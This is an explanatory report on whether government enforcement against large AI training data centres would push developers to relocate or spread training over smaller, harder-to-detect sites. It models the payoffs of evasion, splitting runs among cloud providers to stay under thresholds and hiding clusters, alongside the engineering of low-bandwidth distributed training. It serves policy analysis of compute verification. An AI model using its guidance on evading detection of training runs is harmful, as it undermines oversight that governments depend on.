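# Whether enforcement against concentrated AI compute moves training to dispersed sites

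## Concentrated AI training, enforcement and displacement

The companies that build the most capable AI models train them in a small number of very large data centres. The biggest hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and draw as much electricity as a city. Many proposals for governing AI rely on this concentration, because a government that can find the sites can count the chips, inspect the work and, as a last resort, shut it down. They tend to assume that training will stay at these sites. A developer under pressure might stop training, but it might also move to another country or spread the job over several smaller sites that would be harder for officials to detect. How much enforcement could achieve depends on which option developers would choose and what the alternatives would cost them.

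### What a training run is, and why it happens in one place

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training run sets these numbers. Each chip works through a batch of data, adjusts the weights slightly so that the model fits the batch better, passes the adjustment to the other chips, and begins the next batch. A cluster is a group of chips linked closely enough to work on one run in this way.

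Compute is the computing power that training or running a model uses. Engineers measure a training run by its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step. The total is a product of four quantities:

C = N × p × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, p the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, u the share of that peak that goes into useful work, and t the length of the run in seconds. The usual yardstick for p is Nvidia's H100 chip, which reaches about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. An "H100-equivalent" is that much computing power from any chip. One million H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

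Location isn't in the formula, but it affects u because chips do no training while they wait for each other. Large runs commonly train several copies of the model at once, each on its own share of the data, and the copies then have to exchange their changes and come back into agreement, a process called synchronisation. Specialised high-bandwidth networks make this fast within a site, but it is slower over distance. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every connection along the route adds a fixed delay and that signals in optical fibre travel at only two-thirds of the speed of light.

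Construction and maintenance also favor a single large site. It needs only one set of grid and cooling works and one crew to replace failed parts, and its builder can repeat a single design. Power supply is a reason to spread out, since several modest grid connections are easier to get than one enormous one. Companies still push for giant sites despite this difficulty, which Transformer takes as a sign that splitting a training run makes it considerably less efficient. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because companies also want big sites for serving their users.

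### The largest sites and their owners

At the end of November 2026, the largest known AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI, which tracks such sites, puts its IT power (the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone) at 1,246 megawatts and its compute at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The table shows the five largest sites by power, with the users Epoch AI listed in June 2026.

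| Site | Owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

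These figures are estimates and change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The record has clearly grown, though. It was about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and has since doubled roughly every seven months. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

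Operators also divide data centres among users and run many jobs at once, including answering customers' queries. The figures for site size therefore give only an upper limit on what one site could devote to a single training run.

### Why concentration attracts regulators

A regulator who wants to reach frontier training has few companies to deal with. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled a dataset of about 500 large AI systems and found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The United States held about 75% of the total in March 2025 and China 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity, so the shares are approximate. Konstantin Pilz and his co-author Lennart Heim told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity to train a frontier model, even counting all their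 sites together.

The owner of a site's chips and the developer using them are often different companies, as the table shows. Anthropic trains and runs models on chips owned by Amazon and SpaceXAI, and OpenAI does so on chips owned by Oracle and Microsoft. A government could address an order to either company, so it has two ways to intervene in the same training run. A developer that doesn't own the site can also leave without having to sell a building.

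Concentrated training sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that starts with news, satellite images and earlier research, then moves to permits and company disclosures. Where nobody has published the number of chips, analysts can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. Epoch AI does this without legal power to demand documents, so a government could presumably do better. Their electricity demand also makes the sites easier to detect, since a site drawing hundreds of megawatts needs either a very large grid connection or its own generators.

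Smaller sites are harder to find, however, especially those below 100 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites in its database in September 2026 held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, which leaves more than half elsewhere. The capacity for the very largest runs at one place is concentrated, but AI chips in general are more widely spread than a list of famous sites suggests. The case for expecting dispersal rests largely on that difference.

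### What enforcement has reached so far

The mildest measure available to governments is a duty to report, which requires a developer to tell an authority about its runs or its accidents. A licence goes further by requiring permission before a run starts. A cap forbids runs above a certain size, usually set by a compute threshold, which is an amount of computing power above which a legal duty or ban applies. Inspectors can visit a site to check its activity. Authorities can also deny the site chips or electricity, order it to close or, at the extreme, attack it by sabotage, cyber operation or military strike.

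By December 2026 governments had used several of these measures around AI training without stopping any training. In the United States, the Trump administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Six large companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the administration. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed with officials on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board-level review of compliance by 31 January 2027. Neither step limits how much AI training anyone may do.

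Measures on chips are stronger. A new US rule requires cloud providers to obtain export licences and show that their customers include no restricted entities, and gives them 90 days to apply. Nvidia has told server makers to stop shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, which cites the Financial Times. The rule affects future supply and rented access, but chips already in place keep running unless a provider fails to get its licence.

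European authorities have stopped data centre construction for reasons unrelated to what the sites would compute. Tom's Hardware's *Finland orders Google to stop work on two AI data centers* reports that Finland's licensing agency ordered a Google subsidiary to halt construction at two sites until it completes environmental assessments. It also reports that Denmark has paused new requests for data centre grid connections, after demand reached 60 gigawatts in a country whose peak consumption is about 7. TechRadar's *Google ordered to stop new AI data center* describes a case in Belgium, where inspectors found a Google data centre nearly complete without an approved permit and a regional official told about 300 workers to stop. A training ban would need the same sequence of inspection and stop order, but the Belgian case shows that an inspection can come after the structural work is finished.

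The closest American case restricted access to finished models but not training. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic responded by suspending both for all users, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Florida targeted development itself in September, when it asked a court for an injunction, so far not granted, to halt OpenAI's work on new models. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports the attorney general's argument that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology.

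News searches up to early December 2026 found no case of a government forcing a large training cluster to stop. They could have missed one, especially an unpublished order in China, a local ruling on one site's electricity, or an attack that neither side made public.

Voluntary pauses provide no evidence of what developers would do under an order they opposed, because a company has no reason to evade a pause it chose. For example, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would postpone the main training stage of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. No authority compelled the delay, and Anthropic can end it when it likes.

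Whether enforcement moves training to dispersed sites therefore has to be inferred from the cost of splitting a training run, the supply of chips, the odds of detection, and cases in which governments acted against other activities that could move.

### Forms of displacement

Criminologists have studied such movement for decades. When police concentrate on one street, some of the crime there may stop, and some may move elsewhere or change form in response. Criminologists call this movement or change of form displacement. The displacement rate is the share of the suppressed activity that reappears. If an order ended ten training runs and three of them resumed elsewhere, the rate would be 30%. Sometimes crime instead falls in places the police didn't target, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

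Thomas Reppetto distinguished five forms of crime displacement in 1976, and Robert Barr and Ken Pease discussed a sixth, the change of offender, in 1990. All six have a counterpart in AI training, although the criminal vocabulary fits badly because most training is legal.

- Place: a developer moves its run to a data centre in another country.
- Time: a developer brings a run forward to finish before a cap takes effect, or waits for a temporary ban to lapse.
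- Method: a developer trains the same model across several smaller sites instead of one large one.
- Target: a developer drops its largest general model and trains a smaller, specialised one that the rule does not cover.
- Offence: a developer gives up training a new model and puts its chips to work getting more out of an existing one.
- Offender: the developer stops, and a competitor outside the regulator's reach trains a similar model for the same customers.

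Some forms of displacement undermine a policy's purpose more than others. If the aim was to prevent models above a certain capability, a switch to smaller models may count as success, while the arrival of a less careful competitor could make matters worse. Both outcomes would look equally successful if enforcement were measured by the number of sites closed.

Two kinds of displacement matter most for large training sites, and public debate often conflates them. Relocation moves training to another jurisdiction, where the new site may be just as large and just as visible to satellites. The first government loses its legal authority over the training run, but the engineering hardly changes. Dispersal moves training from one large site to several smaller ones, possibly within the same country. If the sites stay in the country, the government keeps its authority but may no longer be able to detect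 the training, and the developer loses efficiency. A developer could relocate and disperse at once, but the remedies differ. Agreements with other governments help against relocation, while better detection or control over chips helps against dispersal.

Dispersed training takes two forms. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose separate names for them because policy writing so often treats them as one. Distributed training takes place across physically distant sites under one coordinating organisation. They give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example, in contrast with xAI's Grok 3, which was trained at a single location. In decentralised training, many independent contributors supply the hardware and no central body coordinates them. The closest example is INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on contributors' chips over ordinary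 internet connections. It had about 10 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. Because no project had removed central coordination entirely by 2025, ownership is the more practical test, and a run counts as decentralised when no single party owns the hardware. Usage remains loose, and both Transformer and Pilz and colleagues write "decentralised" where Kryś and colleagues would write "distributed".

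Enforcement is much easier against a distributed run than a truly decentralised one, because a distributed run still has an owner with a bank account and a legal address, whom a court can order to stop every site at once. A decentralised run would have no such owner, and if some contributors dropped out, the rest could continue. Almost all the organisations that can assemble frontier amounts of compute today are of the distributed kind.

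Developers also have a reason to spread out that is unrelated to the law. Kryś and colleagues expect limits on electricity at any one place to push more developers towards multi-site training, and several were already doing it by 2025, when no government was threatening to close their clusters. A multi-site run therefore doesn't prove that enforcement displaced training unless there is also evidence that the developer would otherwise have stayed in one place.

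## When a developer disperses, relocates or stops

A developer facing an order against its largest site would compare what it could gain by obeying with what it could gain by carrying on in some other way. Economists have analysed lawbreaking as this kind of choice since the 1960s. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment* (first published in 1968), argued that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of the same time and resources. In this theory, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. The theory arguably suits AI developers better than burglars, since a company planning a large training run has already estimated what it will cost and earn.

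### What each option is worth

A developer has four options when a government forbids its training run. It can comply and spend the money on something else, break the rule at the same site, disperse the run over several smaller sites, or relocate it to another country.

In Becker's formula, an offender gains an income Y from the offence and pays a fine f with probability p:

Expected utility = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

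U converts money into satisfaction. The offender keeps Y even when the police catch him. A developer whose run the authorities stopped would probably lose the unfinished model as well, so its expected payoff from dispersal is:

(1 − P)V − kC − PF

V is the value of the finished model, C is the cost of training it at one site, and k is the dispersal penalty, which is how many times as much compute a dispersed run needs to match a run at one site. P is the chance that the authorities detect the run and stop it. F is what the developer then loses besides the model, such as fines, confiscated chips and government contracts. Setting k = 1 gives the payoff from staying at one site and breaking the rule.

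P depends on the number of sites. If inspectors have a chance q of finding any one site, that site escapes with probability 1 − q, and all n sites escape with probability (1 − q)^n. If the discovery of one site exposes the whole run, then:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Finding one site may expose the others, though this is debatable. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that inspectors at one site may find evidence linking it to the others, but accepts that an evader can make this difficult. MIRI's proposed international agreement to prevent dangerous AI development depends on catching such operations, so MIRI's confidence warrants some caution.

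A developer that relocates still risks being stopped by the first government, which may persuade the host country to act or cut off the supply of chips. If the probability of being stopped is r and the run costs m times as much abroad, the expected payoff from relocating is (1 − r)V − mC − rF.

### A worked example

Suppose V is 300, C is 100 and F is 200, in any unit of money, and complying is worth 0. The numbers are illustrative, but the values of k follow engineering estimates of what it costs to split a run.

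| Option | Sites (n) | Dispersal penalty (k) | Chance of finding each site (q) | Chance of detection (P) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Stay and violate | 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% | −200 |
| Disperse | 8 | 1.5 | 2% | 15% | +75 |
| Disperse | 100 | 2.46 | 2% | 87% | −380 |
| Disperse | 100 | 2.46 | 0.1% | 10% | +6 |

The eight-site run has an 85% chance of escaping detection, so the model's expected value is 255. Subtracting 150 for compute and 30 for the expected loss leaves 75. With a hundred sites and the same q, the developer does worse than if it had not dispersed, because it pays for almost two and a half times the compute and inspectors still have an 87% chance of finding it.

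Whether dispersal beats compliance can therefore depend on the number of sites. It does so only while P is below (V − kC)/(V + F). With eight sites that limit is 30%, which allows a q of up to 4.4%. With a hundred sites the limit is about 11% and q can be no higher than 0.11%, so each site would have to be nearly forty times harder to find than each of the eight. Whether smaller sites are that much harder to find depends on the inspectors' methods. If the dispersal penalty were above 3, the developer would lose money even with no risk of detection.

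Relocation could be better than either. If moving abroad raised costs by 30% and left a 10% risk that the first government stopped the run, the expected payoff would be 120. Dispersing across eight sites would be the better choice only if that risk exceeded about 19%.

Dispersal may also be legal. If a rule limits the size of each site but not of the whole run, the developer has nothing to hide, so P is zero and the eight-site run has a payoff of 150.

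### Heavier fines and better detection

A government might respond to illegal dispersal by raising the fine, F, which would make every illegal option less attractive. Adding 100 to F raises the expected fine by 80 for a developer that stays put but by only 15 for one with eight sites, because inspectors are less likely to catch the dispersed developer. Making eight-site dispersal unprofitable would require raising F alone from 200 to about 705, or q alone from 2% to 4.4%.

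A 1% rise in P hurts the developer more than a 1% rise in F, because a developer that is detected loses its model as well as paying the fine. In Becker's theory, by contrast, a proportionately higher fine offsets a lower chance of conviction for an offender who is indifferent to risk, and the government saves money on police.

Evidence on ordinary crime also favours detection over heavier penalties. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from reviews of the research that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. It is uncertain how far this applies to companies, whose lawyers can estimate a fine in advance.

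Fines can also change how offenders behave. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, complains that theorists of law enforcement largely ignored what violators do to avoid getting caught, which he considers half of the problem in practice. Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, add such efforts to Becker's framework. An offender in their analysis chooses how much to spend on avoidance, x, to minimise the total expected cost of the offence:

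p(e, x)s + x

Here s is the sanction and p is the chance of detection, which rises with the authority's effort e and falls with x. If e stays the same, a higher sanction makes it worthwhile to spend more on avoidance. Dispersing to escape detection is one form of this spending, and in the eight-site example it is 50, the extra cost of compute.

In Friehe and Miceli's analysis, heavier fines can increase the number of offences only if the authority responds by reducing its own enforcement effort. If inspection stays constant, heavier fines should leave fewer violators, but those who remain would have more reason to disperse.

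### Counting what moves

Even where dispersal is profitable, much less training may take place than before. Suppose that enforcement stops 100 units of training, and that developers then move 40 units of their budget to dispersed sites at a dispersal penalty of 2. Each unit of training now costs twice as much, so the 40 units of budget buy only 20 units of equivalent training. The net reduction is 80%. In general:

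Net reduction = 1 − b/k

where b is the share of the old budget that moves. The displacement rate in this example is 20%, because it measures the training that reappears. Someone who counted the chips at the new sites would arrive at 40% and underestimate the effect of enforcement.

These developers get less training for a fixed budget, whereas the developer in the earlier example spent more to get the same model. Which case is more realistic depends on how easily a developer can raise money and buy more chips. If all 40 units of training moved and the developers paid 80 to keep them going, the net reduction would be only 60%.

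A full count must also include developers that the government didn't target. If a competitor abroad expanded by 30 units to serve the suppressed developers' customers, the net reduction would fall from 80% to 50%. If other developers instead cut back by 10 units because they feared similar treatment, the net reduction would rise to 90%, an example of diffusion of benefits.

A large net reduction in training can still fail to achieve a policy's purpose. Twenty units of training could be many small runs or one very large one, and the difference matters to a government worried about dangerous models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says a training threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. A single dispersed run that produced a dangerous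 model on unmonitored clusters would violate the first condition, even if enforcement had suppressed most other training.

### Conditions for displacement

The calculation yields five conditions under which a developer would disperse in response to enforcement:

- It has a strong motive. The finished model must be worth more than the full cost of training it at dispersed sites.
- The dispersal penalty is low. In the example, each increase of 0.1 in k costs the developer 10 and reduces the chance of detection it can tolerate by two percentage points.
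- Chips are available. A run that would occupy a million H100-equivalents for 90 days at one site needs 1.5 million of them at k = 1.5, or the same million for 135 days.
- Detection is weak enough to keep P below the break-even limit.
- No lawful use of the money is better. If the developer could earn 100 by complying, it would have no reason to disperse for an expected 75.

A developer may accept a higher dispersal penalty or a greater risk of detection to train a more valuable model, but it still needs enough chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, reports that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. It says they could probably trace much of the rest too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a cluster built from untraced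 chips. The limit doesn't apply to a developer that disperses openly, because it can use chips that officials already know about.

A developer also needs a strong motive to relocate, but secrecy matters much less. It needs a host country with enough electricity and chips, and a home government that can't or won't pursue it there.

When several alternatives are profitable, criminology can help predict which one a developer would take. POP Center's *Step 12*, part of a guide to problem-oriented policing, advises police to look for the easiest change an offender could make, which is usually to something similar. *Displacement* (Hesseling 1994), a review of the research, reports that offenders most readily switch to targets they know or that share the features of the original crime. The idea of shared features comes from *Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke 1987), which calls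 them "choice-structuring properties". By this reasoning, a developer that already links several sites would find it easier to disperse than one that has only trained in one place, and a developer that already rents capacity abroad would find it easier to relocate.

### Which developers meet the conditions

Large listed companies have the engineering ability to disperse training but little chance of hiding it. Microsoft, Google and others are building gigawatt-scale data centres that they can connect to each other, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. A company could split a 10-gigawatt training run among ten one-gigawatt sites. That would solve its electricity problem, but each site would be nearly as large as Colossus 2 and just as visible from above. Governments could also track these companies' chip purchases across all their data centres,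 as Transformer points out.

Listed companies also have more to lose, because an illegal run would endanger their other businesses. Auditors and shareholders would ask where the money had gone. Complying costs them less than it would cost a pure AI developer, because they can use the same chips to serve customers. They are therefore more likely to comply, challenge the order in court or relocate legally than to train in secret.

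Relocation might need official approval. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the location of frontier data centres as increasingly a strategic choice and raises the question of which workloads should be allowed in which countries, and under what conditions. If governments restricted where companies could train, r would rise. Brookings also warns that today's investments could become impossible to reverse. A company that had already built abroad would have a low m, and its home government would have lost some of its influence before issuing any order.

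A start-up may have a stronger motive, because one model can make up almost all of the company's value. It also can't lose more than it owns. If bankruptcy limited F to 50, the expected payoff from eight-site dispersal would rise from 75 to about 98. Fines therefore deter it less, although threatening to prosecute its managers could still work.

Start-ups' main difficulty is getting chips. They usually rent them, so a cloud provider can see how much they use. Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several providers so that no single workload reaches a regulatory threshold. They consider it hard to detect unless the providers share information. Transformer proposes that the government organise this. A start-up could disperse a modest run this way, but a frontier run would need so many chips that even part of it would make the start-up one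 of a provider's largest customers. Anthropic, which trains on other companies' chips, would have the same problem at a much larger scale.

States differ from both. A model's value to a state may include military advantage, which is hard to weigh against a financial cost. If a state were caught, the penalty would be sanctions or an attack by other states. A state can also order its own electricity companies, cloud providers and regulators to keep quiet, which removes much of the evidence that would expose a company.

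A state might not need to disperse. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult to conceal but doesn't rule out hiding one, and a government that could do so would avoid the dispersal penalty. Other states would presumably look for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, expects the United States and China to rely on their own analysis as well as joint inspections.

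### How far to trust the calculation

The formula for P treats the sites as independent, but they probably wouldn't be. They would share an owner, a budget and perhaps a supplier, and investigators could trace any of these without first finding a site. If these shared links had an 18% chance of exposing the eight-site run, in addition to the 2% chance at each site, the developer's expected profit would disappear. Shared features can also help the developer. If inspectors miss one site because their method is poor at finding that kind of site, they will probably miss the others too, which makes P lower than the formula gives for the same q.

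The result changes even more if finding one site doesn't expose the rest. Suppose inspectors can close only the sites they find, and the developer loses a proportionate share of the model's value and of F. With a hundred sites and a q of 2%, the developer expects to lose two sites, and its payoff rises from −380 to +44. Whether a run spread over many small sites is profitable may depend more on what investigators can learn from one site than on how often they find one.

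Neither developers nor governments know the probabilities. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that public information gives little basis for estimating what intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods. If q were 6% instead of 2%, the eight-site run would lose 45 instead of gaining 75. A developer that thought both values equally likely would still expect a profit of about 15, but a slightly more pessimistic one would comply. People who offend and escape arrest tend to lower their estimate of the risk, so one successful dispersed run could encourage another.

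An average also doesn't show how much a developer could lose. The expected value of 75 combines an 85% chance of gaining 150 with a 15% chance of losing 350. A board that feared bankruptcy might refuse those odds, and the founders of a failing company might accept worse ones.

The calculation also treats the developer as a single decision-maker, although a large run needs many people and any of them could report it. If 500 employees knew about an illegal run and each had a 0.1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 39% chance that at least one did. That alone exceeds the 30% limit for the eight-site run. The draft treaty relies partly on such reports, since people working on a secret project may also worry about advanced AI.

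Past cases give this some support. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) finds that at least 90% of the whistleblowers it examined were employees of the organisation responsible, and at least 87% appeared to have moral motives. The sample includes only people who came forward, so it can't show how many others knew and kept quiet. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, which gives employees a reason to stay quiet, though legal protection could weaken it.

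## What it costs to split a training run across sites

The worked example used a dispersal penalty of 1.5 for eight sites and 2.46 for a hundred. The figure for eight comes from experiments on small models, and the figure for a hundred is extrapolated from them. Both assume that the sites have only slow connections to each other. The penalty would be much smaller for a developer with a few large sites and its own fibre-optic cables. For a run over thousands of small sites, the penalty is still largely guesswork.

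### What the sites have to exchange

Engineers usually split a run between distant sites by data parallelism, in which each site trains its own full copy of the model. One step of training goes like this:

1. All the sites start with identical copies of the weights.
2. The developer divides a batch of text among the sites according to their computing capacity.
3. Each site calculates how to change every weight so that the model predicts its share of the text better. This set of changes is the gradient.
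4. The sites send each other their gradients and average them.
5. Every site applies the averaged changes to its copy. The copies are identical again, and the next batch begins.

Apart from rounding, the outcome is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch, so the model is no worse for the split. The cost lies in step 4, when the chips may have nothing to do until the exchange finishes. Its length is roughly:

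Synchronisation time = data sent ÷ bandwidth + delay along the route

A gradient contains one number for every weight, so a large model has a large gradient. Epoch AI considers a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on a home internet connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. At 32 bits per number, sending one gradient and receiving another would transfer about 43 trillion bits and take about eight days. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of up to 63 million, which works out to about 235,000 updates. Over the home connection, the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. To finish each exchange in ten minutes, the developer would have to shrink the model to about 600 million parameters.

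A developer with a few large sites can buy much faster links between them and keep the same training method. With many small sites, those links would cost too much, and the developer has to change the method so that the copies of the model exchange far less data.

### Large sites on dedicated fibre

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a design for a 10-gigawatt training run. Epoch AI picked 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Each plant would have a data centre nearby, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect the data centres. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GB200-generation chips and could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

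The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. That takes about 1.8 million updates, each requiring 4.8 seconds of computing. In every exchange, neighbouring sites must send 72 trillion 16-bit numbers between them. A 6-petabit-per-second connection would carry these in about 190 milliseconds, and the signal would take another 24 milliseconds to cross the network. The exchange therefore adds less than 5% to the computing time, or at most five days to a 100-day run, so k in the earlier formula is at most about 1.05.

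The network would carry six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to construct the data centres, and the racks of chips would cost about another $150 billion.

These results depend heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from research on smaller training datasets. If batches larger than DeepSeek's 63 million tokens were useless, each step would last only 0.27 seconds and the same exchange could lengthen the run by about 80%. Extra bandwidth would help, but the 24-millisecond delay would remain and add about 9% by itself. Other assumptions are pessimistic. For example, the 5% figure is for a run in which all computing stops during an exchange, but a site can start sending one part of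 the gradient while still calculating another.

The developer would also face difficulties that k doesn't include. It would need permits in many places, both for the data centres and for a cable route across state lines. With more links, more could fail, and engineers would have to schedule work and save progress across all the sites. Epoch AI expects companies to keep to single campuses while they can get the electricity and to split runs mainly above 10 gigawatts, but that forecast is about power shortages, not enforcement. A government order would give the developer an immediate reason to split its runs, but it would still have to build the links, so this option is mostly open to developers that already have linked sites when the order arrives.

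Splitting a run across an ocean is harder. Even with all of MAREA's capacity, one exchange for the 72-trillion-parameter model would take nearly six seconds, longer than the computation before it. A developer that wanted to move half of such a run to Europe would need many more cables or a different training method.

Actual multi-site runs, such as GPT-4.5's, have been far more modest. Lockwood's *multicluster training* quotes an OpenAI paper on power as saying that the largest jobs can occupy "multiple datacenters in the same grid". This suggests that a developer's sites are often fairly close together.

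Nvidia tested a longer distance by training Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, at a single data centre with 3,072 chips as a baseline, and then across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. Its software reduced the traffic between the sites and split the rest into pieces that could be sent while the chips kept computing. A signal covers 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about five milliseconds, so distance alone is a small obstacle. The test is good evidence that the method works for a large model, but weaker evidence about frontier runs, because the 10-gigawatt design has more than a thousand times as many chips and each additional site could add delay.

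Commercial links are getting faster too. DriveNets (2026), a networking company, announced that it had joined two clusters of Nvidia H200 chips 52 miles apart at 111.2 terabits per second. At that speed, the exchange that takes eight days on a home connection would take about 0.4 seconds. DriveNets is advertising its own product, but Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are also developing equipment to connect AI sites across campuses or regions.

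In the worked example, lowering k from 1.5 to 1.05 would raise the expected payoff of dispersing across eight sites from 75 to about 120, and the chance of detection the developer could tolerate from 30% to 39%. However, the example assumes inspectors have only a 2% chance of finding each site, which is hard to believe for a 300-megawatt data centre on a dedicated fibre ring.

### Small sites on ordinary links

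A run spread over many small sites needs a method that can survive on little bandwidth. The best known is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. The sites no longer exchange anything after each batch. Each of M sites starts from the shared weights θ, trains alone for H steps, and ends up with its own weights, θ_m. The sites then average the distances they have travelled:

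Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

The method updates the shared weights using Δ and momentum, which carries over part of the updates from earlier rounds. Every site then receives the new weights, and the next round begins.

With H = 500, the sites communicate one five-hundredth as often, and Epoch AI reports that Douillard's team found only a small loss of quality. The loss occurs because each copy learns only from its own data for 500 steps and drifts away from the others. Averaging the drifted copies usually produces a slightly worse model than training one model on all the data at a single site.

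Developers can also compress what the sites send. One approach, quantisation, stores each number in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 32. Another, sparsification, sends only some of the numbers, such as the largest changes. A site can keep a record of whatever it left out and add it to a later message, so that the information arrives late but isn't lost. Applied to the DeepSeek-sized model on a home connection, the savings multiply:

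| Method | Total time spent on exchanges |
|---|---|
| Exchange after every step, 32 bits per number | 5,000 years |
| Exchange after every 500 steps | 10 years |
| The same, with 4 bits per number | 15 months |
| The same, sending a quarter of the numbers | 4 months |

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, eliminates much of the remaining time that chips spend waiting for data. It divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them one at a time while the chips continue training on slightly outdated values. This also spreads the traffic evenly, whereas the original method left the connection idle for hours and then overloaded it.

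The last row of the table is theoretical because it assumes that the savings combine perfectly, which nobody has shown for a model of this size. Memory also limits how small a site can be. Each copy has to hold the whole model, and 671 billion parameters at 16 bits take up 1.3 terabytes, enough to fill at least 17 H100s before training starts. The smallest useful site for such a run would therefore be a small server room, even if a household internet connection were fast enough.

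Some developers avoid the memory problem by dividing the model among computers. Pluralis Research gives each computer a few of the model's layers, and each computer passes its intermediate results to the next. The company has trained an 8-billion-parameter model using a method that compresses these results by up to a hundred times. The approach suits larger models better, because computation grows with the square of a model's width, while traffic grows only in proportion to the width.

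Small data centres usually have better connections than a house, and they would need them to keep their chips busy. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the bandwidth a 671-billion-parameter run would need between sites. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary data parallelism needed 687 gigabits per second. DiLoCo needed 72 with an exchange every 100 steps and 28 with one every 300. A developer that let its chips sit idle half the time could manage with 1.7 gigabits per second. A developer with poor connections can therefore compensate to some extent by using extra chips, if it has them.

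### How the penalty grows with the number of copies

The main evidence on how much quality DiLoCo loses comes from experiments by Charles and colleagues at Google. They trained models of nine sizes, from 35 million to 10 billion parameters, first in the ordinary way and then with DiLoCo, using up to eight copies of each model that exchanged results every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it wasn't trained on, was with DiLoCo.

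| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Using more copies makes the result worse, but less so for larger models. With two copies, the larger models even did slightly better than with ordinary training, apparently because the momentum step itself helps. The gap from ordinary training doesn't always shrink with size. With four copies, it was 0.18% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.29% for one with 10 billion, although the settings for those two models were predicted, not tuned.

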